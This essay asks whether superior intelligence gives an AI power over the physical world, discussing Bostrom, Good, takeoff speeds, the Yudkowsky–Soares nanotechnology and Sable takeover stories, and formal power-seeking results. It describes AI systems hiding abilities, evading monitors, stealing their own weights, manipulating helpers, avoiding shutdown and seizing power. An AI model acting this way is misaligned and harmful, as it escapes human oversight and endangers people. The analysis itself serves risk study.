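# Does intelligence give power over the physical world? Nanotechnology, grey goo and fast AI takeoff

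## The question, and the terms it needs

Some well-known arguments for worrying about artificial intelligence (AI) include the claim that a system far more intelligent than people would soon be able to rearrange matter and command energy on a large scale, often by inventing molecular machines that copy themselves. This claim rests on five premises, about intelligence, experiment, chemistry, human help and the speed of copying, and a reader can accept one and doubt another. The simpler underlying question is how much power over matter and energy a system would gain from thinking far better than any person.

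Human history suggests that intelligence gives a great deal of power over the physical world. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) attributed humanity's dominance on Earth to the ingenuity of its brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth, and called brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. But those brains worked through hands, draught animals, furnaces and other people, over thousands of years. Intelligence was necessary for that dominance. How much power a further increase would give, and how soon, is a separate question.

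It helps to distinguish three terms. Cognitive capability is how well a system reasons, predicts, plans and designs. Physical capacity is the machines, materials, energy and labour an agent can direct at a given time. Power is the range of outcomes the agent can bring about in its current situation, given both. A bridge engineer locked in a cell keeps her cognitive capability but has almost no physical capacity. A telephone and a line of credit would greatly increase her power without changing her cognitive capability.

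*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides power more finely, treating it as a function of cognitive capability, autonomy, access to resources, delegated authority and coordination with others, all within an environment of institutions and controls. The paper leaves the form of the function open, so it is more of a checklist than a formula. It still helps show how a program with no robot body can have large physical effects if people or other software act on what it writes. A system of modest cognitive capability can also matter a great deal if enough organisations install it, or if it runs something critical.

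### What any physical change needs

Any deliberate change to the physical world takes five things: knowledge of what to do, actuators, materials, energy and time. An actuator is anything that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor, a valve or a hired worker. Thinking supplies the knowledge. It can also help an agent get the other four or use less of them, but it cannot replace them.

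Heating a tonne of water from 20°C to 100°C takes a fixed amount of heat, whoever plans the job. Each kilogram needs about 4.19 kilojoules per degree, so the total is 4.19 × 1,000 × 80, or roughly 335,000 kilojoules, which is 93 kilowatt-hours (kWh). An ordinary electric element uses 93 kWh of electricity to supply it. A better designer can install a heat pump, which uses electricity to move heat into the water from somewhere cooler instead of generating all of it. If the surroundings are at 20°C, even a thermodynamically perfect pump would need about 11 kWh, and real machines need a good deal more. Better pump design can therefore cut electricity use by a factor of eight or nine at most.

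Much the same applies to time. A 3-kilowatt element, about as powerful as the one in a kitchen kettle, would take 31 hours. A 93-kilowatt heater would take one hour, but someone would have to obtain the heater and a suitable supply cable. An intelligent agent might persuade someone to lend it a boiler, but it would still need that physical equipment.

A more capable agent may avoid a physical limit by finding a different task that serves the same purpose. The person in the example who asked for hot water may only have wanted it sterile, and a filter or an ultraviolet lamp would sterilise it with far less energy. An argument from physical limits is therefore safe only where the goal includes the thing that is limited, as it would if the person needed the water to be hot.

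Engineers who connect AI to machines work with a longer version of the same list. The basic unit in *Physical AI* (2026) is a physical system that combines perception, computation, execution, verification and maintenance, and an isolated model provides only part of that. Theoretical plans tend to leave out maintenance, but a remote plant that runs for a few hours is a very different asset from one that runs for years without a local crew. Mistakes also do more damage than in software, because a bad cut uses up steel and can't be deleted like a bad line of code. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that errors in physical systems can spread through sensing, reasoning and actuation and have material consequences.

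Of the five needs, time shows the difference between thought and matter most clearly, because thinking can speed up enormously while most of the physical world cannot. In his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human brain. A teacup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, but to such a mind the fall would seem to last an hour and a quarter. Bostrom expects that this mind would prefer to work with digital objects, or to act through nanoscale manipulators, because small limbs can move faster than large ones. That is one reason tiny machines come up so often in arguments about superintelligence.

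*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a toy simulation to model how waiting for physical tests slows an agent down. Simulated agents search for improvements by running tests, and each test takes a hundred times as long in the physical setting as in the digital one. Even the oracle, an idealised agent, needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting, against 9.4 in the digital one. Raising an agent's intelligence from the superintelligent level to the maximum made it only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast. Much of this follows from the assumptions that tests are necessary and take a fixed time. The physical problem was also structured differently from the digital one, so test length may not explain the whole gap. The simulation cannot show how many real tests a very good thinker could skip.

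### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The definition covers only thinking, not physical resources such as factories or armies. Bostrom distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and vastly better.

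None of the three is all-powerful, even at purely mental work. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, illustrates this with noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). A superintelligence would play perfectly but still could not beat a person who also played perfectly, because the game would end in a draw. In a real match that it was strongly motivated to win, it might sabotage the opponent instead, but it would need some means of acting in the world to do so.

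The idea that intelligent machines could design even more intelligent ones goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) held that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Its best-known passage, reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

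In current usage, an intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems at an increasing rate. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) illustrates how fast such a loop could accelerate with an AI that starts on 1 January at one breakthrough every nine days, where each breakthrough speeds up the work by a tenth. If that means each wait is a tenth shorter than the last, the waits are 9 days, 8.1 days, 7.3 days and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 9 ÷ 0.1 = 90 days. Shortly before the end of March, the AI is making a breakthrough every second. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that thinking alone can shorten every step. If each breakthrough also needed one day of training or testing that could not be shortened, the AI would never make more than one breakthrough a day.

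Good's deduction has a similar gap, because it covers designing machines but not building them. For software the gap is narrow at first, because a better program can run on existing chips, but it widens once the program needs more of them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models what the software could do separately from what anyone can deploy. Deployment depends on power, cooling, networking and data centres, which grow only as fast as they can be built. In one illustration, usable computing capacity grows at 0.25 a year, doubling in about three years. Better algorithms counteract this limit by reducing the computing needed for a given level of capability, so the net effect depends on which moves faster.

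### How fast is a fast takeoff?

Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. It begins when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has access to modern information and tools, and ends at "strong" superintelligence, well beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last and relates each speed to what people could do in that time.

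| Takeoff | Duration | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Negotiate treaties, train experts, try one approach after another |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions and security systems, without time to develop new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely almost entirely on preparations already in place |

During a takeoff, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimisation power" (the skilled effort spent on improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). Bostrom expected effort to rise sharply near human level, partly because the work would attract more interest and money, and partly because the system would start to contribute. Past a "crossover" point, most of the improvement would come from the system itself. He therefore thought a slow takeoff improbable, but granted that a fast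 or moderate one has no precedent. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took far longer.

The ratio is true by definition, so the argument depends on the numbers, and Bostrom offers few. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on this chapter, breaks the argument into ten steps and identifies the most disputed one: that a high ratio before crossover either produces explosive growth or means that crossover is close. An example with Google shows how far off crossover can be. If staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, and Google makes search 10% faster, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, which is far too little feedback to produce explosive growth. *Superintelligence 6* also gives a reason to doubt that a new human-level AI would find easy gains, such as reading the whole internet or buying more hardware: its developers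 would already have used them on the way up. Large language models have since supported that doubt, because developers trained them on much of the public web, with enormous amounts of hardware, long before anyone could call them superintelligent.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, prefers to measure takeoff by the doubling time of the world economy. Doubling time is how long a growing stock of machines, organisms or output takes to double. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Christiano's prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Much of that output is things somebody has to dig up, make or deliver, so it may not rise in step with cognitive capability, which is what Bostrom measures. A system could go from human level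 to superintelligence in a week while the world's steelworks produced the same amount of steel as the week before.

For physical capacity to grow explosively as well, something would have to multiply it. One candidate is an industrial explosion, a feedback loop in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. The more dramatic candidate is molecular nanotechnology, a proposed form of manufacturing in which tiny machines place molecules at chosen positions. Its basic operation is mechanosynthesis, making or breaking chosen chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. A molecular assembler is a proposed nanoscale machine that builds structures this way. The favoured building material is diamondoid, which to nanotechnology writers means any stiff, densely bonded solid resembling diamond, but to chemists means a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons.

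A replicator is a machine or organism that makes copies of itself from materials in its surroundings, as bacteria do. Grey goo, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1986, is a scenario in which uncontrolled replicators convert the living world into copies of themselves. Replicating assemblers would matter so much to the argument because they would let a very small physical capacity, perhaps one vial of working machines, grow into a very large one without anybody building a factory.

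### Why the speed matters

How long people would have to notice and respond depends on how quickly superintelligence could lead to physical power. If it took days, only safeguards already in place would help. If it required purchases, hiring and construction, other people would have months or years to spot it, provided they were looking. Even that could be too little time to respond well. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that decisions would have to be made much faster than human institutions can handle, with no time for long deliberation or trial and error.

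Repeated doubling leaves less warning than people intuitively expect. *Superintelligence FAQ* imagines 100 colonists on Mars whose numbers double every twenty years, on a planet with room for 10 billion, where nobody worries until Mars is three-quarters full. On those assumptions, the colony reaches three-quarters after about 523 years and runs out of room about eight years later. (The published figures, 458 and 464 years, do not quite follow from the assumptions.) Going from three-quarters full to full always takes about 0.4 of a doubling time, which is about five months for robots that double every year and 25 minutes for replicators that double every hour.

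## The argument that a superintelligence would take over with nanotechnology

The best-known version of this argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on AI risk. Yudkowsky (2006) set it out in a draft chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published in a book on global catastrophes in 2008. Like Bostrom, he started from what human brains had already achieved. Human intelligence produced guns and later tanks, but people who call intelligence no match for a gun, he wrote, talk "as if guns had grown on trees".

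An AI on a computer would still need a way to turn its plans into tanks or something more effective. Yudkowsky suggested that it could use nanotechnology instead of building tank factories.

### From mail-order DNA to "diamondoid bacteria"

The chapter's central idea is "rapid infrastructure", meaning some way of acting on the world on a large scale and at something closer to the AI's own speed of thought. Yudkowsky sketched one route to it:

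1. The AI learns enough about how proteins fold to write DNA sequences whose proteins will do chosen jobs.
2. It emails the sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order. Some already advertised a 72-hour turnaround.
3. It finds one person whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials that arrive.
4. The proteins form a crude machine in water. Like a ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions, this machine follows orders from outside, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
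5. The crude machine builds better machines, which build better ones still, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky guessed that this would take about a week once the AI had solved the folding problem. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would have the equivalent of more than 19,000 years to think in that week. He added that even he might find a better plan with that much time.

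Some details of the plan are shaky. At the upper limit of human hearing, sound in water has a wavelength of about 7.5 centimetres, so a speaker could not send instructions to one molecular machine without also reaching its neighbour. It could broadcast the same instructions to all of them, which might be enough for a beaker of identical machines. The larger gap is that Yudkowsky gave one sentence to the hardest part of the plan, getting from soft protein machinery to general-purpose assemblers.

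Bostrom retold the mail-order story in his 2014 book as part of a longer takeover scenario. In it, an AI improves itself, hides its abilities and preparations, and strikes only when resistance would be useless. Nanofactories it has already spread across the globe might then produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots everywhere at once. Bostrom also described takeovers through politics, financial markets or hacked weapons. These would need no new weapons technology, but he thought they might be needlessly slow compared with machinery that works at molecular speed.

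Yudkowsky returned to the scenario in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will kill everyone. It begins the same way, with emailed DNA sequences, a duped helper and a beaker. The resulting nanofactory builds "diamondoid bacteria", which run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They might spread around the world on the jet stream, enter people's bloodstreams and wait for a timer. Yudkowsky wrote that losing to such an AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead "within the same second". In the earlier chapter, people died mainly because the AI had another use for their atoms, whereas in the 2022 version it attacks them deliberately and without warning.

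"Diamondoid bacteria" is Yudkowsky's own phrase for machines that would not be bacteria in the biological sense. He later said that he had mostly switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to build diamond lattices by mechanosynthesis. He also spoke of covalently bonded equivalents of biology. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, hold diamond together, but they also link every protein chain from end to end. Most of the attractions that keep the folded chain in shape are weak. The new wording is therefore poor chemistry if it implies that living things lack covalent bonds. It is also less specific, because wood and a huge range of other materials are covalently bonded, whereas a chemist can ask how anyone would make diamondoid.

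### How much nanotechnology is left in the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, contains a long fictional story in which an AI called Sable takes over. Scott Alexander retells it in *Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Sable evades its monitors, gets copies of itself out of the company, steals cryptocurrency and recruits helpers, some of whom think Sable is their AI boyfriend. It uses these resources to set up robot factories and biological laboratories.

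Sable then releases a virus that feels like a light cold and, a month later, gives each infected person an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Governments and companies give Sable enormous computing power to search for cures, and put AI to work across the economy to make up for the lost labour. Sable does not kill everybody yet, because it needs people to maintain its data centres. Once it is superintelligent, it replaces them with automated factories and androids, or with nanotechnology, whichever is ready first.

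*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) gives a similar order of events. Sable invents microscopic self-replicating factories only after the pandemic and after becoming superintelligent, and then covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. The story therefore relies on nanotechnology, at most, for its ending, because Sable has already gained its decisive advantage through theft, persuasion, a virus and people's growing dependence on AI.

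Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the book's online supplement, that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument", and that their story deliberately does not assume a general ability to manufacture things atom by atom. They still think a superintelligence probably would have an overwhelming technological advantage of this kind, but they don't want the case for danger to depend on it. The same page describes replicators that double every hour and drift unseen through the air until almost everyone has inhaled one. All of them then release a lethal dose of botulinum toxin at the same moment.

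### The five premises

The full nanotechnology argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. More intelligence brings more power.
2. A sufficiently capable system can work out designs with little slow experiment.
3. Someone or something can build molecular assemblers.
4. The system can get existing people and equipment to make the first ones.
5. The machines then multiply too fast for anyone to stop them.

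The versions differ a good deal in how many of these they use.

| Version | Intelligence brings power | Little experiment | Assemblers | Human help | Unstoppable copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, briefly | Yes |
| Bostrom (2014), nanofactory strike | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in secret | Yes |
| Bostrom (2014), politics or hacking | Yes | Hardly | No | Yes | No |
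| *AGI Ruin*, the "same second" attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, briefly | Yes |
| The Sable story (2025) | Yes | For the virus | Optional, at the end | Yes, on a large scale | No |

Every version in the table depends on the first premise. The versions without assemblers rely much more on human help. Yudkowsky's original AI needs one person to mix some vials, while Sable needs much of the world economy to keep working for it.

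All five premises concern what an AI could do, and none shows that it would do harm. Yudkowsky called inferring that an AI will do something because it could the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but nobody should expect one unless making it would serve the superintelligence's goals. MIRI's argument for expecting dangerous goals is about how developers train AI systems, and it doesn't depend on whether nanotechnology is possible or easy.

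### The scenario as a lower bound

Yudkowsky called the *AGI Ruin* scenario his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI would kill everyone. He meant that it shows the least such a system could do, and that a real superintelligence would choose something at least as effective, which people might not recognise until it was too late. On this view, finding flaws in the beaker scenario does little to weaken the argument, because the AI would use a plan without those flaws.

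It is sometimes sensible to predict a result without predicting the method. Yudkowsky gave the example of riding to the airport through an unfamiliar city with a friend at the wheel. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he knows where the car will end up. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the book's newer example, the chess program Stockfish, which will beat any human with moves nobody can predict. The book calls such outcomes "easy calls" and the details "hard calls".

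Both examples assume that the goal can be reached from the starting position. The friend has a car, and there is a road to the airport. Stockfish begins with a full set of pieces and has a long record of wins. If the car had no wheels, Yudkowsky could not use the friend's driving skill to predict when he would arrive. The dispute is over whether a superintelligence inside a data centre has a route to physical power, so neither comparison can settle it.

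In these arguments, "lower bound" can also refer to the claim that future machines could do at least as much as some known or calculated example. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* starts with algae, whose existence proves that solar-powered factories about a micron across (a thousandth of a millimetre) can copy themselves in less than a day.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that engineers could do much better than evolution. Natural selection works by small changes, nearly all of which have to be useful immediately, and it cannot go back and redesign. For example, the giraffe's laryngeal nerve runs from the brain down the neck, around the aorta and back up to the throat, a path of about fifteen feet. In the giraffe's fish ancestors that path was more or less straight. Evolution would need several simultaneous mutations to reroute the nerve, none of them useful alone, while a designer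 could simply choose a shorter path.

To show how much room for improvement there might be, Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell by Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology theorist. It is a hollow diamond or sapphire-like sphere one micron wide. Freitas calculated that its walls could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, but his design uses only 1,000 for safety. At that pressure, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. A person with enough of them could hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that building one is "another matter entirely".

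They treat *Nanosystems* (1992), Eric Drexler's technical book on molecular machinery, in the same way. Drexler often chose crude designs because they were easier to analyse. For example, he designed computers that used sliding diamond rods instead of electricity. Four years later, he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle analysed a less cautious design and estimated that it would release 10,000 times less heat per operation. They argue that if the crude design already beats biology, the best possible design must beat it by more.

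That reasoning is sound for performance, but cautious estimates of how well a machine would run don't show that anyone can make it. The takeover argument needs a lower bound that is both high and firmly established. Algae exist, so they give a solid bound, but it is a low one, since they have been copying themselves for a very long time without destroying everything else. *Nanosystems* gives a bound high enough for the takeover story, but only in theory.

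A long exchange in the comments on *For FAI*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, was about this gap. A biologist pointed out that living machinery assembles a few dozen standard parts in water, makes frequent mistakes and spends a lot of energy on upkeep. It therefore proves that more machines like that are possible, but is little evidence about precise, solid, dry ones. Another reader answered that birds had shown that flight was possible, but were a very bad guide to how fast or how large a jet could be. The biologist replied that a jet depends on concentrated fuel and on factories, and cannot reproduce. That is a good answer, because the takeover scenario needs machines that outperform living things as jets outperform birds, and that can also copy themselves.

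### "That is science fiction"

People who call this argument science fiction may mean that the idea comes from fiction, that it feels unreal, that it depends on too many uncertain steps, or that nobody can test it. Some of these objections have more merit than others.

The claim is mostly wrong about the origins of nanotechnology, which is usually traced to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, who worked from calculations. He estimated that, at 100 atoms per bit, all the books in the world would fit in a cube about an eighth of a millimetre wide. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a modern two-terabyte memory card holds about a fifty-seventh of that information in a somewhat larger chip. Physics can therefore indicate, decades in advance, where a technology might go, but it is much less useful for predicting when. One reader of *For FAI* was 27 in 1986, when Drexler suggested that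 medicine might overtake ageing within that generation's lifetime, and at almost 54 had seen no sign of it.

The sense of unreality deserves more attention when it comes from someone who knows the subject. *For FAI*, written by someone who designed new arrangements of atoms for a living, complains that the talk of easy nanotechnology "sets off every crackpot alarm I have". The reasons were that moving individual atoms means overcoming steep energy barriers, and that the equations describing atoms become rapidly harder to solve as more are added. Answering these objections would take evidence from chemistry and computation.

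Alexander made a more literary complaint at Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that a story about superintelligence should feel like *The Martian*, where everything sounds normal given the technology, and that Sable's adventures were "unnecessarily dramatic". But he thinks strangeness is weak evidence against a danger. In early 2020, commentators called a global coronavirus pandemic speculative while the virus was still mostly in China. Fears of overpopulation, on the other hand, led governments to forcibly sterilise millions of people to avert a disaster that never came. People who judged these dangers by how strange or alarming they felt would have been misled in one case or the other.

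The complaint about uncertain steps rests on multiplying probabilities. If each of the five premises has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Each added detail lowers that chance, even though a vivid story can make it feel higher. *For FAI* calls nanotechnology a burdensome detail for this reason, and Yudkowsky had warned of the same mistake in his own chapter.

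His defenders answer that an AI needs only one route to work. This helps the argument less than it might seem to, because every route depends on the premise that intelligence brings power. If that premise has a 70% chance of being true, and each of three routes then has an independent 24% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 39%. Adding more routes can push the figure towards 70% but never past it. The numbers are invented, and real routes would not be independent, but the example shows why the shared premise matters more than any detail about assemblers.

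Alexander replies that multiplying uncertainties does not make the result negligible, though he is discussing the whole case for AI danger and not just nanotechnology. He finds it hard to choose honest probabilities that leave less than a 5 to 10% chance of disaster within a decade. But he also objects to a step in the book, where Sable becomes dangerous through a new "parallel scaling technique" that makes it suddenly much more capable when it runs on more chips. In Astral Codex Ten, he describes this as an extra assumption that happens to rule out the gradual, visible progress most other forecasters expect.

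The remaining charge is that the book's thesis is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, made this charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their 2025 response to the book. The worry is that if the thesis concerns only AI systems much more powerful than today's, good behaviour by today's systems cannot count against it.

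Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this in their supplement. They write that an AI people can test without risking their lives "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone, much as a spacecraft tested on Earth has not yet faced the conditions near Mars. This is a fair warning about safety tests, but it also concedes much of the critics' point. Kraus objects that they never make clear why they expect such a sharp break between the two kinds of system. If abilities grow gradually, each generation should reveal something about the next.

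It would be unreasonable to demand a test of the whole extinction scenario before taking it seriously, but people can test parts of the nanotechnology version. Critics once asked how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it for many proteins with high accuracy, which supports part of the scenario. Attempts to build with diamond atom by atom have stalled, and that is evidence against the scenario. The more general claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win is much harder to test. Each time a defender replaces a doubtful method with "something at least as good", the claim becomes harder to refute, but people also have less idea what evidence to look for.

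### Whether nanotechnology carries the argument

Yudkowsky's general claim in *AGI Ruin* is that a sufficiently capable AI with any reasonable channel to the outside world could easily become independent of human infrastructure. Nanotechnology is his concrete example. He also considers an AI dangerous if it can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or manipulate people well enough to act through them.

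Many critics of the nanotechnology story accept much of this. *For FAI* describes being "fully convinced" that a smarter-than-human AI could take control of the Earth by manipulating people, rigging elections and out-planning its opponents. It objected that mentioning molecular machines made a good argument sound bad.

The version in which everyone dies at once, with no warning, is harder to defend without nanotechnology. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone suddenly died in a society like today's, the AI would probably doom itself too, because nobody would be left to run its power stations and replace its hardware. Sable holds back for the same reason. An AI that wanted to survive the attack would first have to build a replacement for most of the human economy without anyone noticing. Microscopic replicators could in principle do that,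 but a complete robotic supply chain, with mines, chip plants and power lines, would be very hard to hide. The critics are therefore right that the no-warning version needs nanotechnology, or another technology that could do the same job just as discreetly.

Without such a technology, a takeover has to pass through places that people control. Kraus finds an opportunity for defence at nearly every step of Sable's story. Better security might have stopped Sable from stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or getting into a biological laboratory. Cheaper AI systems could have monitored its messages for signs of plotting. By then there might also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of them on humanity's side. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents loyal, and that the agents might work together against people.

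The disagreement matters in practice because *AGI Ruin* relies heavily on the "first critical try", the idea that humanity cannot learn from a failed attempt to control a dangerous AI if the failure kills everyone. That is hard to dispute if an AI could take over in a week using nanotechnology made in a beaker. But a takeover that needs years of factories, hired help and public trust could fail partway and leave people alive to learn from it. Sable deals with that risk by doing nothing openly hostile until people can no longer switch it off.

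## Whether more intelligence means more power

The first premise, that more intelligence brings more power, is appealing partly because of how "intelligence" can be defined. Some definitions make the premise almost automatically true, while others make it a claim about the world that could be false, or true only up to a point.

### Intelligence as success

The best-known formal definition belongs to the first kind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work equally well for people, dogs and computer programs. They defined intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that into a formula:

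Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action |
| μ | An environment: a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
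| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

In one of their sample environments, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each right answer. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

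There are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter could not weight them all equally. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. An environment whose shortest description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K, the length of the shortest description, for every environment. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Different weights could rank the same two agents in the opposite order.

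By this definition, a more intelligent agent does better on average, but not necessarily in any particular environment. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who answers yes gets the note. After twelve rounds, a sensible player has learned to say yes, but in the thirteenth the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

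The formula also leaves out much of what matters for physical power. It gives the agent a fixed, finite list of actions, such as left, right, up and down, and scores how well the agent uses them. The bridge engineer has the same score in her cell as outside it, because she is the same agent in a different environment, but her power depends on how well she can do in the environment she is in. The premise is therefore nearly true by definition only if intelligence means average success and physical capacity is set aside.

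If intelligence means cognitive capability, the premise becomes an empirical claim, because a system could reason and plan superbly and still achieve little.

### Power as the options open to an agent

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave power a formal definition in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, starting from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which the world is in one of a set of states, and the current state and the action taken determine the probability of each next state. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state.

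To measure the power that a state gives, they imagine putting a perfect planner there and drawing its goal at random. They work out how well the planner could do, then average over all the goals it might have drawn:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average, over goals R, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight the agent gives to later rewards. V* is the total reward that a perfect planner would collect, with later rewards counting for less. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent had no control over where it started. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average reward per step.

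As a toy example, suppose an agent must permanently choose one option, and each option's value is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A perfect chooser takes the best option, while someone who picks at random gets 1/2 on average. With only one option, the perfect chooser also expects 1/2. With three, the chance that all the values fall below some number x is x³, so the best of them averages 3/4. With n options, the best averages n ÷ (n + 1), so good judgement adds nothing when there is one option, 0.25 when there are three and 0.4 when there are nine.

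Intelligence is therefore more useful where there are more options. The gains shrink in this example because no option can be worth more than 1, so going from nine options to ninety-nine adds only another 0.09. If a few rare options were worth thousands of times as much as the rest, adding options would keep helping. The nanotechnology argument assumes that molecular assemblers are such an option.

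An agent can also use its intelligence to gain options. Suppose it has one option and can open two more, but doing so lowers its result by 0.1. Opening them would raise the perfect chooser's result from 0.5 to 0.65 (0.75 − 0.1) and lower the random chooser's from 0.5 to 0.4, so only the perfect chooser should do it. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result, that in many environments most goals make it best to keep options open and to avoid being shut down. There are exceptions. In one of their small examples, going to the state with more power was best for only a third of goals, because it was a detour for the others. Their proofs covered only perfect planners in finite models, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended them to many imperfect planners.

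Turner and colleagues point out that assuming perfect planning implies any reader has the power to win the lottery, because some sequence of actions would lead them to buy a winning ticket. It would be strange to call this power, so they propose a second measure, which replaces the perfect plan with the best plan the agent knows.

They illustrate it with a world that has five possible final outcomes. Two of them are almost impossible to find, because each requires one particular action out of 10^(10^10), a number with about ten billion digits. If the values are again random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about this world and acts at random expects a value of 1/2. An agent that knows how to reach the three easy outcomes expects 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five expects 5/6. The world is physically the same in all three cases, so the gain comes from knowledge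 alone. In the takeover argument, a superintelligence would gain power the same way, by finding plans that were always possible but that nobody else could see. We would need evidence to know how many such plans exist in the real world.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The usual evidence that more intelligence means more power is a comparison with chimpanzees. People and chimpanzees have fairly similar bodies, and the human brain follows the same basic plan as the chimpanzee brain but is about three times as large. Yet people decide whether wild chimpanzees keep their forests. If a modest difference in brains produced such a huge difference in power, then a system as much more intelligent than people as people are than chimpanzees should have a similar advantage over people.

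David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, objects in *Better without AI* that the growth of human power doesn't match the timing of gains in intelligence. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that made a big difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through culture, and the Industrial Revolution almost certainly did not follow a rise in innate intelligence. Chapman overstates the first point. Stone Age people controlled fire, hunted mammoths and settled most of the world's land, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. But he is right about the timing, since *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and the steam engine is only about 300.

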